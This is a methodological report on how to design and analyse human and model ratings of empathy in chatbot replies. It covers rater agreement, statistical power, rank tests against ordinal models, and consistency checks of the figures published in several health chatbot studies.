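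The three ratings per text in these simulations come from a larger pool of raters. Each participant rates 25 items, so even the smallest simulated study needs 12 participants, and the largest needs 400. An empathy study in which the same three people rate every text provides far less information about how tastes vary. Howcroft and Rieser did not test the Friedman or Wilcoxon tests, so their results support ordinal regression over linear regression, but not over rank tests. In the five-point example above, the Friedman test would need about 10% more prompts than the ordinal model to compare four language models.

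### Simulating a study before running it

Researchers can use the same method to plan a study, but they need realistic values before they have any data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) calls this a paradox and avoids it by simulating all the ratings. Its simulator creates reference ratings, an ideal model whose ratings come from the same distribution, and a second model whose ratings differ by a chosen amount. The researcher then knows which model is better and can vary the number of ratings until a test reliably detects the difference.

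*Roleplay-doh* (2024) studied AI-simulated patients created by counsellors. The researchers wanted to know whether patients that followed principles written by the counsellors were better than those that did not. They simulated 300 trials using a linear mixed model with random effects for the judges, and concluded that five judges would give 80% power.

The accuracy of such an answer depends on the assumed variation, particularly in raters' preferences. Suppose raters prefer one model by one point on average, with a standard deviation of one point between raters. A t-test on each rater's average difference between the models then has 80% power with ten raters but only 40% with five, however many texts they read.

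## Experiments on how consistently people rate empathy

The size of study needed depends on how closely raters agree. Several experiments have measured agreement on empathy, and it ranges from almost none to fairly strong, depending on who the raters are, what question they answer and how much the replies differ.

### Experts, crowd workers and language models

The most detailed evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026). They used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another person offered support. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions:

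- **Empathetic Dialogues:** three five-point questions about empathy, relevance and fluency.
- **EPITOME:** three three-point questions about expressing warmth, exploring feelings and showing understanding.
- **Perceived Empathy:** nine seven-point questions, mostly about how a reply would make the other person feel.
- **Lend an Ear:** six five-point questions about behaviour, such as giving unsolicited advice.

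Three experts and three language models each gave 1,050 ratings, answering the relevant questions for all 200 conversations. The experts were communication scholars who co-wrote the paper. Between 1 and 11 crowd workers, members of the public paid for small online tasks, had rated each conversation.

Krippendorff's alpha among the experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 depending on the question, with a median of 0.55. Among the models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), it ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, with a median of 0.60. Kumar and colleagues used weighted kappa to compare the groups. Its median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its results table supports 0.33.

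These figures slightly favor Gemini because its scores were compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's score, and its prompt included three example conversations with expert scores. The crowd's scores were also compared with the expert median and were usually averages themselves, yet they agreed less with the experts. Training did not solve the problem for the EPITOME workers either, who had up to an hour of it, with feedback on 100 practice ratings.

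Part of the gap arises because the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which lowers kappa but would not affect a ranking. They also interpreted some replies differently. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive, but four crowd workers put it in four different categories.

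Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong about what comforts people. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the people who shared their problems may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make the two sets look alike. Even so, the result is a reason to prefer ordinary raters when studying how users feel about a reply, though such a study will need more of them.

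### Why agreement depends on the question

The table below shows weighted kappa for six of the questions. The first column of figures is the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The second compares the experts' median score with the crowd, and the third compares it with Gemini.

| Question, in brief | Between experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much practical support, such as advice, did the reply give? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
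| Does it try to explore the person's feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Did it show understanding of the person's feelings? (the "empathy" item) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Does it express warmth or compassion? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

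Raters agree most about features they can identify directly in the text. A question that explores someone's feelings usually ends in a question mark, and advice is easy to recognise. Raters find it harder to judge whether a reply shows understanding, because they have to infer what the writer understood and how the other person would react to the reply.

The "empathy" item is the closest to the single five-point question used in most chatbot studies. The experts agreed moderately with each other on this item, but the crowd's scores had little relation to theirs, and Gemini agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with each other. The study's general conclusion that models are nearly as reliable as experts therefore does not hold for the item most relevant to this report.

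Asking more questions helps only if they measure different things. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the experts' answers to other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. Asking separately whether a reply would make someone feel validated, affirmed, accepted and seen adds little to asking just one of those questions. Questions about specific behaviours, such as whether a reply asks a question or gives advice, are more informative, though a reply can do either without being empathetic.

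Agreement also depends on how much the replies vary. People wrote all the replies in this study, and some were plainly poor. Replies from current chatbots are more alike, so raters may agree less about them. The scoliosis reviewers, for example, barely agreed about Claude's replies.

### Agreeing on the order of two replies

Raters who use the scale differently could still agree about which of two replies is better. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings to check automatic measures of empathy in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, a paper mainly about whether training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. The average and spread of scores differed greatly from person to person, but people generally rated an empathetic reply above a neutral or cold reply to the same question.

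Ranking within each rater's scores works best in this situation. Pooling the raw scores instead gives more weight to people who use more of the scale. Suppose one rater gives replies X and Y scores of 5 and 2, while two others each give them 3 and 4. X has the higher mean (3.67 against 3.33), although two of the three raters preferred Y. The first rater may feel more strongly or may just use more extreme scores, and we can't tell which from the data.

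However, the paper could not measure how often individual raters agreed on the order of the replies in a pair, because each participant saw at most one reply to any question. Three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the median scores.

The published percentages show how often automatic evaluators matched the order of those medians for two kinds of reply pair. In the subtle kind, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and an unempathetic reply with similar length and practical content. For example, when a user had packed all the kitchen utensils before eating a takeaway, both replies suggested chopsticks, but only one added "Don't be too hard on yourself". In the obvious kind, the empathetic reply was paired with a short neutral one. The ranges below cover the six main evaluators.

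| Pair | Everyday questions | Questions with a correct answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 50–55% | 65–75% | 55–61% |
| Obvious | 86–100% | 58–100% | 85–99.7% |

Near-ties counted as disagreements, so guessing would match the human order less than half the time. For subtle everyday pairs, the match was still poor. The evaluators may have missed real differences, or the human medians may have been too noisy to order the replies reliably. The near-perfect results for obvious pairs show only that the medians are reliable when the difference is large. Similarly, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that participants reliably recognised replies that followed the norms of empathic communication as more empathetic.

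Having the same people rate both replies would have reduced the noise. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, about 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between raters, and about 50% came from neither raters nor texts. Both sources add noise to the comparison when different people rate the two replies, but only the second does when the same people rate both. On these figures, five people who rate both replies give as precise a comparison as two separate groups of eight who rate one reply each.

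### When each rater sees only a few replies

A researcher who wants conclusions about people in general needs many raters, and few of them will agree to read hundreds of replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 500 people each rated between 4 and 8 of the 593 replies to 101 Reddit posts. Three language models wrote 303 of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote the other 290. Each reply received at least four ratings. The study collected about 1% of the 296,500 ratings it would have had if everyone had rated every reply.

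This design rules out a Friedman test with raters as blocks. Each rater saw a random mix of replies, with at least one from a human and one from a model. Many raters would have had no score for one of the models, and the replies they rated usually belonged to different posts. The Durbin test would not have worked either, because the missing scores followed no balanced plan.

An analyst could still average each reply's ratings and use the 101 posts as blocks, since all three models answered every post. Random assignment would keep lenient raters from systematically raising one model's scores. But different people would have rated the three replies to each post, so differences in their leniency would add noise to the comparison.

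The study instead used a linear mixed model with random effects for raters and replies, which does not need complete rows. An ordinal mixed model could have used the same data. Collecting only a few ratings per person also limits how much each person's taste affects the results. If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is between 1.3 and 1.7 for someone who contributes a few ratings, compared with 5.9 for someone who contributes 50.

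Human replies had a mean rating of 3.71, clearly below the three models' means of 4.14 to 4.20. The models' 95% intervals extended about 0.11 points either side of their means and overlapped almost completely, so the design was precise enough to distinguish the models from people but not from one another.

### Rating, ranking or choosing between two

Raters can choose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, used this method with 300 conversations. Judges picked the more supportive of two possible next replies without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Human judges agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. Language models acting as judges agreed with the humans 78.7% of the time, but this fell to 61.3% for pairs on which the human judges had no clear consensus.

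According to the method description, judges could not declare a tie, but the results include ties in 17.4% of comparisons between humans and models. The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.673 suggests that ties were allowed, because 79.5% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.67 for three options with that share of ties, but about 0.59 for two equally common choices.

To turn choices into a ranking, *HEART* uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system a strength θ and assumes

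P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The benchmark converts these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Pairwise choice removes differences in how people use a rating scale and can separate two replies that would both get a 5, but it does not show whether either reply is good. It also takes more judgments as the number of models grows, because four models make six pairs and ten make 45. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

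A choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is. *HEART* therefore asked judges to rate the strength of each win from 1 to 5 and weighted the win by that rating. This again assumes equal steps between ratings, since a win of strength 4 counts as much as two wins of strength 2.

The benchmark's confidence intervals are also too narrow. For a system with n comparisons, the benchmark uses a standard error of 1/√n for the system's strength, θ. The standard error would be at least 2/√n even if the n choices were independent and unweighted, and they were not independent because the same judges made many of them. Hippocratic AI, which co-wrote the benchmark, also made the second-place system, Polaris 4.0, so outside replication would be useful.

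Raters can also rank all the replies. In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to analyse a person's emotions, beliefs and intentions before answering long requests for mental health support in Chinese. In their human evaluation, the model had a "Win@1 rate" of 44.30%, apparently the share of cases in which raters ranked its reply first. If raters compared all six systems in the paper, a model would rank first about 17% of the time by chance.

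A first-place rate leaves out most of the information in a ranking. A model that comes first 44% of the time could come second or last in all the other cases, and the difference would matter to a user. Reporting the full rankings would keep this information, and a Friedman test could be run on them directly.

| Method | Judgments for four replies | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 4 scores | The order of replies with the same score |
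| Ranking | 1 order | How good the replies are, and the gaps between them |
| Pairwise choice | 6 choices | How good the replies are, the gaps, and a clear order if the choices form a cycle |

Ratings are more useful than rankings or pairwise choices for most empathy studies, provided that the same people rate every model. Ratings can be converted to ranks, but not the other way round. Comparing replies side by side also draws attention to differences that a user who sees only one reply might not notice. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues kept the two versions apart for a related reason, to avoid "direct comparison shortcuts". If most replies would get a 5, though, ranking or pairwise choice is more likely to reveal a difference.

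### What rater noise does to W and to power

When the rows are raters, noise moves W towards 1/N, the value expected by chance with N raters. With three raters, an average correlation of 0.55 between them gives a W of 0.70. A correlation of 0.13, as in the scoliosis study, still gives 0.42, which would count as moderate agreement in many papers.

When the rows are prompts, noise makes the better model win less often. Suppose one model's reply is truly more empathetic than another's on 70% of prompts. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions and there are no ties, a single rater will prefer the better model on a proportion of prompts equal to

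Φ(0.524 × √r)

where r is the correlation between two raters' scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With perfect agreement this is Φ(0.524), or 70%. The table applies the formula to the highest, median and lowest alpha among Kumar and colleagues' experts, and to the scoliosis reviewers' correlation. The last two columns give the number of prompts the sign test needs for 80% power at the 5% level.

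| Agreement between raters | Wins for the better model, one rater | W with many prompts, one rater | Prompts needed, one rater | Prompts needed, average of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70% | 0.16 | 47 | 47 |
| 0.78 | 68% | 0.13 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.55 | 65% | 0.09 | 84 | 59 |
| 0.29 | 61% | 0.05 | 157 | 84 |
| 0.13 | 57% | 0.02 | 347 | 147 |

These numbers are rough, because alpha is not exactly a correlation and raters may agree less about replies to the same prompt than about replies in general. They also leave out differences in raters' taste, which adding prompts cannot average away. The same two models can have a W of 0.13 or 0.02 depending on the raters, so effect sizes from different panels are not directly comparable. The number of prompts needed rises roughly in proportion to 1/r. A study with 50 prompts and three raters has a reasonable chance of detecting this difference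 in a single comparison at the median level of expert agreement, but would probably miss it at the scoliosis reviewers' level.

Random noise does not increase false positives, because it is as likely to favour one model as the other. A significant result from inconsistent raters is therefore still evidence that their ratings differ between the models, but a non-significant result is weak evidence that the models are equally good. If raters share a bias, such as mistaking length or polish for empathy, they will agree with one another, and a larger study will make the wrong answer look more certain.

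## How published studies use these tests

The Friedman and signed-rank tests are standard in some fields and rare in others. Syiem and Velloso searched the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, for full papers that mentioned questionnaires or Likert items. They sampled 100 of the 558 results, and 94 of the sampled papers analysed ordinal data. They recorded the method used for each quality a study measured, so one paper could contribute many analyses.

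| Purpose | Total | Most common methods |
|---|---|---|
| Omnibus tests | 257 | 71 analyses of variance, 70 Kruskal–Wallis, 60 aligned rank transform, 56 Friedman |
| Pairwise comparisons | 309 | 61 signed-rank, 54 paired t-tests, 39 unnamed, 34 rank-sum |
| Regression and similar models | 28 | 9 linear mixed models, 8 cumulative link mixed models |

The signed-rank test was also the most common follow-up to the Friedman test, so researchers often start with a test that uses only the order of the scores and continue with one that also needs the distances between them. Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of the 527 tests they could classify (61%) need those distances, and that only eight analyses used the cumulative link mixed models they recommend. Researchers did not name the test for one in eight pairwise comparisons. The survey did not record corrections for multiple comparisons, so it can't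 show how common the Bonferroni correction is.

An older review, *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019), found even less use of rank methods in research on computer-generated text. It covered 135 papers from specialist conferences over ten years. Of the 85 that used ratings, 68 analysed them as if the steps between scores were equal, and only three of those justified this. Fourteen treated the ratings as ordinal, and the other three gave too little information to tell. The most common nonparametric tests were the chi-squared test and the Mann–Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test). Both assume independent observations, so neither suits a study in which the same people rate every system.

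Sönning (2025), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, describes a similar pattern in linguistics. In a review of 4,441 publications from 16 journals between 2012 and 2022, the vast majority of researchers who used rating scales converted the answers to numbers, almost always equally spaced ones. Only one paper chose other values, scoring its four response options 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 to leave a deliberately wide gap below the top category.

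Experiments on how people understand such labels support that choice. On a scale from 0 to 10, Sönning gives average positions of 2.4 for "slightly", 3.5 for "somewhat" and 8.7 for "very much". Empathy scales often use similar words, so an analyst could repeat a signed-rank test using numbers from such experiments. In a case study in *Ordinal response scales* (Sönning, 2024), scores based on these experiments changed the statistical conclusions.

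### Five chatbot studies

In April 2026, three teams put health questions to the same five chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini.

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, asked about mouth ulcers.
- Gong, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, asked about hand, foot and mouth disease. Gong also co-wrote the mouth ulcer study.
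- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, asked about survival, recurrence and related worries.

Two other studies used different systems. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about eyes from YouTube comments, using four kinds of instruction with each model, for 16 configurations. In *Comparative Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Education on Platelet-Rich Plasma*, Krueckel, Szymski and colleagues (2026) asked three models about injections prepared from a patient's own blood.

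| Topic | Compared | Prompts | Who rated the replies | Score analysed | Blocks | Empathy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth ulcers | 5 chatbots | 30 | 5 dental clinicians, not blinded | Consensus | 30 prompts | W = 0.036, p = 0.361 |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 5 chatbots | 20 | 5 reviewers, not blinded | Consensus | 20 prompts | W = 0.112, p = 0.061 |
| Lung cancer | 5 chatbots | 53 | 5 health professionals, blinded | Mean | 53 prompts | W = 0.613, p < 0.001 |
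| Eye conditions | 16 configurations | 400 | Language models | Majority vote | 400 prompts | χ² = 1874.6, W = 0.31, p < 0.001 |
| Platelet-rich plasma | 3 models | 10 | 5 orthopaedic surgeons, blinded | Individual ratings | 50 question–rater pairs | Gemini rated lowest; no test statistic in the text |

The first three studies tested the same products in the same month, yet W for empathy ranged from 0.036 to 0.613. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Questions about survival give a chatbot more reason to express sympathy than questions about mouth ulcers. Only the lung cancer raters did not know which chatbot had written each reply. The versions also differed. Gong and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, and Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Thinking. DeepSeek had the highest median for hand, foot and mouth disease, and Gemini had the highest for lung cancer, so a ranking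 from one medical topic may not hold for another.

W was largest for lung cancer, even though the chatbots' median empathy scores ranged only from 4.0 to 4.6. The medians for hand, foot and mouth disease ranged from 2 to 4, but W for lung cancer was more than five times as high because the chatbots kept a more consistent order from prompt to prompt.

One chatbot could account for most of that consistency. Suppose Gemini had scored higher than the other four chatbots on 61% of the lung cancer prompts, with those four tied, and all five had tied on the remaining prompts. The tie-corrected W would then be 0.61. Jiang and colleagues describe pairwise tests only for safety, so readers cannot tell which chatbots differed significantly in empathy.

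In the eye study, two language models (Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3) scored each reply, and a third (Llama 3.3) settled disagreements. The scale had three levels, 1 (dismissive or insensitive), 2 (neutral and respectful) and 3 (explicit emotional acknowledgement or support). An ophthalmologist and a trainee checked 640 of the 6,400 replies. Weighted kappa was 0.80 between the automated scores and the ophthalmologist's, 0.74 between the automated scores and the trainee's, and 0.65 between the two doctors'. The automated scores are therefore a reasonable substitute for the doctors' on this scale, which mostly measures what is visible in the text, but they don't show whether a worried patient would feel understood.

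The Friedman test on 16 configurations also combines the effects of model and instruction. The published means suggest that the models account for most of the result. Averaged over the four kinds of instruction, the means were 2.71 for Claude, 2.65 for Gemini, 2.35 for OSS-20b and 2.12 for GPT-5.2. Changing the instructions moved a model's mean by at most 0.19. A cumulative link mixed model with terms for model and instruction could test the two effects separately.

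### Checking the published figures

W, the Friedman statistic and the number of blocks are linked, so readers can check any one against the other two. The table below also includes Ünyılmaz (2026), *Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models*, which compared five models' answers to 12 questions about Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer that mainly affects children and young adults. Two surgeons gave each answer one score from 1 to 4 for overall quality and described its empathy only in words.

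| Topic | Published figures | What they imply | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth ulcers | 30 prompts, W = 0.036, p = 0.361 | χ² = 4.3, p = 0.36 | Yes |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 20 prompts, W = 0.112, p = 0.061 | χ² = 9.0, p = 0.06 | Yes |
| Eye conditions | 400 prompts, χ² = 1874.6, W = 0.31 | 397 to 410 blocks | Yes |
| Platelet-rich plasma, overall quality | 50 pairs, p = 0.0021 | χ² = 12.3, W = 0.12 | Not with the pairwise results |
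| Ewing sarcoma, overall quality | 12 questions, χ² = 59.2 | More than 12 blocks | No |

The check can also clarify which unit a study analyzed. Gong and colleagues describe their unit of analysis as a single response, and they had 100 responses. But their W and p-value are consistent only with a test on 20 blocks, so they correctly compared the chatbots within prompts. In the mouth ulcer study, Wang and colleagues stated explicitly that the prompt was the matched unit, and explained that they used one consensus score per reply to avoid treating five related ratings as independent.

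Krueckel and colleagues also stated their blocks, but they used question–rater pairs, which are not independent because each surgeon contributed ten of the 50 rows. A correlation of just 0.12 among each surgeon's rows would produce a design effect large enough to make the result for overall quality non-significant.

Their pairwise results do not fit the Friedman result either. They used Dunn's test, which compares rank sums, and reported Bonferroni-adjusted p-values of less than 0.001 for ChatGPT-3.5 against Gemini and 0.014 for ChatGPT-3.5 against ChatGPT-4. Rank sums that far apart in 50 rows would give a Friedman statistic of at least 14.3, not 12.3. They may have run the two tests on different tables, or the pairwise p-values may not include the correction.

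The Ewing sarcoma study compared five models on 12 questions, so its Friedman statistic could be at most 48 if each question counted once. The published statistic is higher, so Ünyılmaz probably ranked the models within each of the 24 question–rater pairs, which would make W 0.62. The standard deviations support this. Gemini's scores in the published table are eleven 2s and one 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.29. Counting each score twice gives 0.28, the published figure.

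Using questions as blocks does not change the main conclusion. The Friedman test on the 12 rows of the published table gives χ² = 35.0 (p < 0.001). On the same rows, ChatGPT still scores higher than Gemini (p = 0.005) and Grok (p = 0.010) in exact signed-rank tests with a Bonferroni correction.

The difference between ChatGPT and Claude that Ünyılmaz reports as significant (p = 0.046) is not significant under an exact test or after correction for multiple comparisons. The means and standard deviations imply that ChatGPT got four 4s and twenty 3s, while Claude got a 3 every time. Four differences in the same direction have an exact p-value of 0.125. The normal approximation gives 0.046 before correction, and multiplying by ten for the ten pairs of models raises it to 0.46. It is also unclear which model scored highest. DeepSeek's scores in the table average 3.25, above ChatGPT's 3.17, but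 the paper prints DeepSeek's mean as 2.87.

Some researchers use tests for independent groups on matched data. In *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, Yüceer-Çetiner, Kazan and colleagues (2025) put the same 20 questions about jaw surgery to three chatbots, and three surgeons rated the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Median empathy scores were 5 for Gemini, 4 for Claude and 3.5 for GPT-4 (p < 0.001). The methods section lists the Kruskal–Wallis test but no test for matched data. The finding probably stands, since ignoring the matching mainly reduces statistical power.

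### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result can mean that two models are alike or that the study was too small to separate them. Krueckel and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality between ChatGPT-4 and Gemini, and wrote in their abstract that the two "performed similarly in several categories". But the surgeons rated 40% of ChatGPT-4's replies as excellent and only 22% of Gemini's. With ten questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

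Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake. Their W of 0.036 is almost exactly the 0.033 expected by chance for 30 prompts, but they still write that non-significant findings "do not establish equivalence". Gong and colleagues make the same point, which matters more for their study. Their W of 0.112 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.065 between prompts. If that were the true value, a study with 20 prompts would detect the difference only about 40% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 47 prompts. With the same W, two more prompts would have made their result significant.

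Both teams also published bootstrap intervals for W, which few studies do. The intervals were 0.009 to 0.179 for mouth ulcers and 0.031 to 0.341 for hand, foot and mouth disease, so the data do not rule out moderate differences between the chatbots. The intervals are somewhat high because resampling raises the average W from 0.036 to about 0.07 in the first study and from 0.112 to about 0.16 in the second. Because W cannot fall below zero, Wang and colleagues treat the intervals as descriptive and use the p-value to judge significance.

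Showing that two models are practically equal takes a different analysis, called an *equivalence test*. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the confidence interval excludes differences that large. Suppose two models are equally good, 30% of prompts are ties, and the smallest difference that matters is a gap of ten percentage points between wins and losses. A study would then need about 600 prompts, more than any of these studies had, for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence with the usual 90% interval.

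### Testing whether raters agree

Ünyılmaz applied a Mann–Whitney test to the two surgeons' scores, found no significant difference (p = 0.293) and took this as confirmation of "strong inter-rater agreement". The test checks only whether one rater tends to give higher scores than the other. Suppose one rater scores five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. They rank the replies in opposite order, but the test gives p = 1 because each used every score once. A small study also tends to produce a non-significant result even if one rater is more generous.

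The methods section also mentions Cohen's kappa, which does measure agreement, but the results section gives no value for it. The Mann–Whitney test is not evidence that the two surgeons agreed, although the standard deviations suggest that they agreed well for most of the models.

The other studies report suitable coefficients. In the mouth ulcer study, the clinicians scored every reply independently, and Wang and colleagues locked those scores before the discussion that produced the consensus. Consensus scores agree by definition, so they would have hidden any disagreement. The intraclass correlations for the six rated outcomes, including empathy, were between 0.852 and 0.858. However, the clinicians could see the chatbots' names, so shared expectations may have raised the figures. For empathy, the jaw surgeons reached 0.641 and the blinded lung cancer raters reached 0.881, which suggests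 that high agreement is possible when raters can't see the names.

Krueckel and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.09 for overall quality and therefore advise caution about their comparisons.

### Testing many outcomes

Health studies seldom rate empathy alone. Wang et al. and Gong et al. each tested 13 outcomes: safety, accuracy, empathy, four measures of information quality and six readability formulas. If the chatbots did not differ and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 49% at the 5% significance level. The actual chance is probably lower because the outcomes are related, especially the readability formulas.

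Both teams used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct the pairwise comparisons within each outcome. This procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. Neither team corrected the omnibus tests across the 13 outcomes, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

A correction would have made little difference. Holm's procedure would make one of the five significant readability results in the mouth ulcer study non-significant (Coleman–Liau index, p = 0.012), and one of the six in the study of hand, foot and mouth disease (Gunning Fog index, p = 0.030). The empathy results were not significant even without a correction.

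The problem would be more serious if a study of 13 outcomes found a difference only in empathy, with p = 0.03, and put that result in its title. Choosing one main outcome in advance reduces this risk. Wang and colleagues chose safety, so a significant result for empathy, a secondary outcome, would have needed confirmation. A study about which model is most empathetic should make empathy the main outcome.

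### Significant differences with equal medians

Health studies usually summarise ordinal scores with medians, which can hide differences that the Friedman test detects. In the eye study, Bulla and colleagues also scored each reply's completeness from 1 to 3. All 16 configurations had a median of 3, yet the Friedman test gave χ² = 723.5 (p < 0.001, W = 0.12).

These results are consistent because the Friedman test does not compare medians. The mean completeness score was 2.96 for the best configurations and 2.62 for the worst. If no reply got a 1, 96% of replies from the best configurations got full marks, compared with 62% from the worst. The difference between 4% and 38% of replies leaving a question unanswered could matter a great deal to a patient.

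The empathy scores in the lung cancer study have the same problem. Four of the five chatbots had a median of 4.00, and for three of those four, the middle half of the scores were all 4.00. These three chatbots look identical in the summary, although their remaining scores may have differed.

Counts are more informative than medians when most replies get the same score. If a study reported how many of each chatbot's replies received each score, and on how many prompts each chatbot outscored each of the others, readers could see what produced the p-value and judge whether the difference matters. For five chatbots, this takes five rows of score counts and ten pairs of win and loss counts, which would fit in a supplement.
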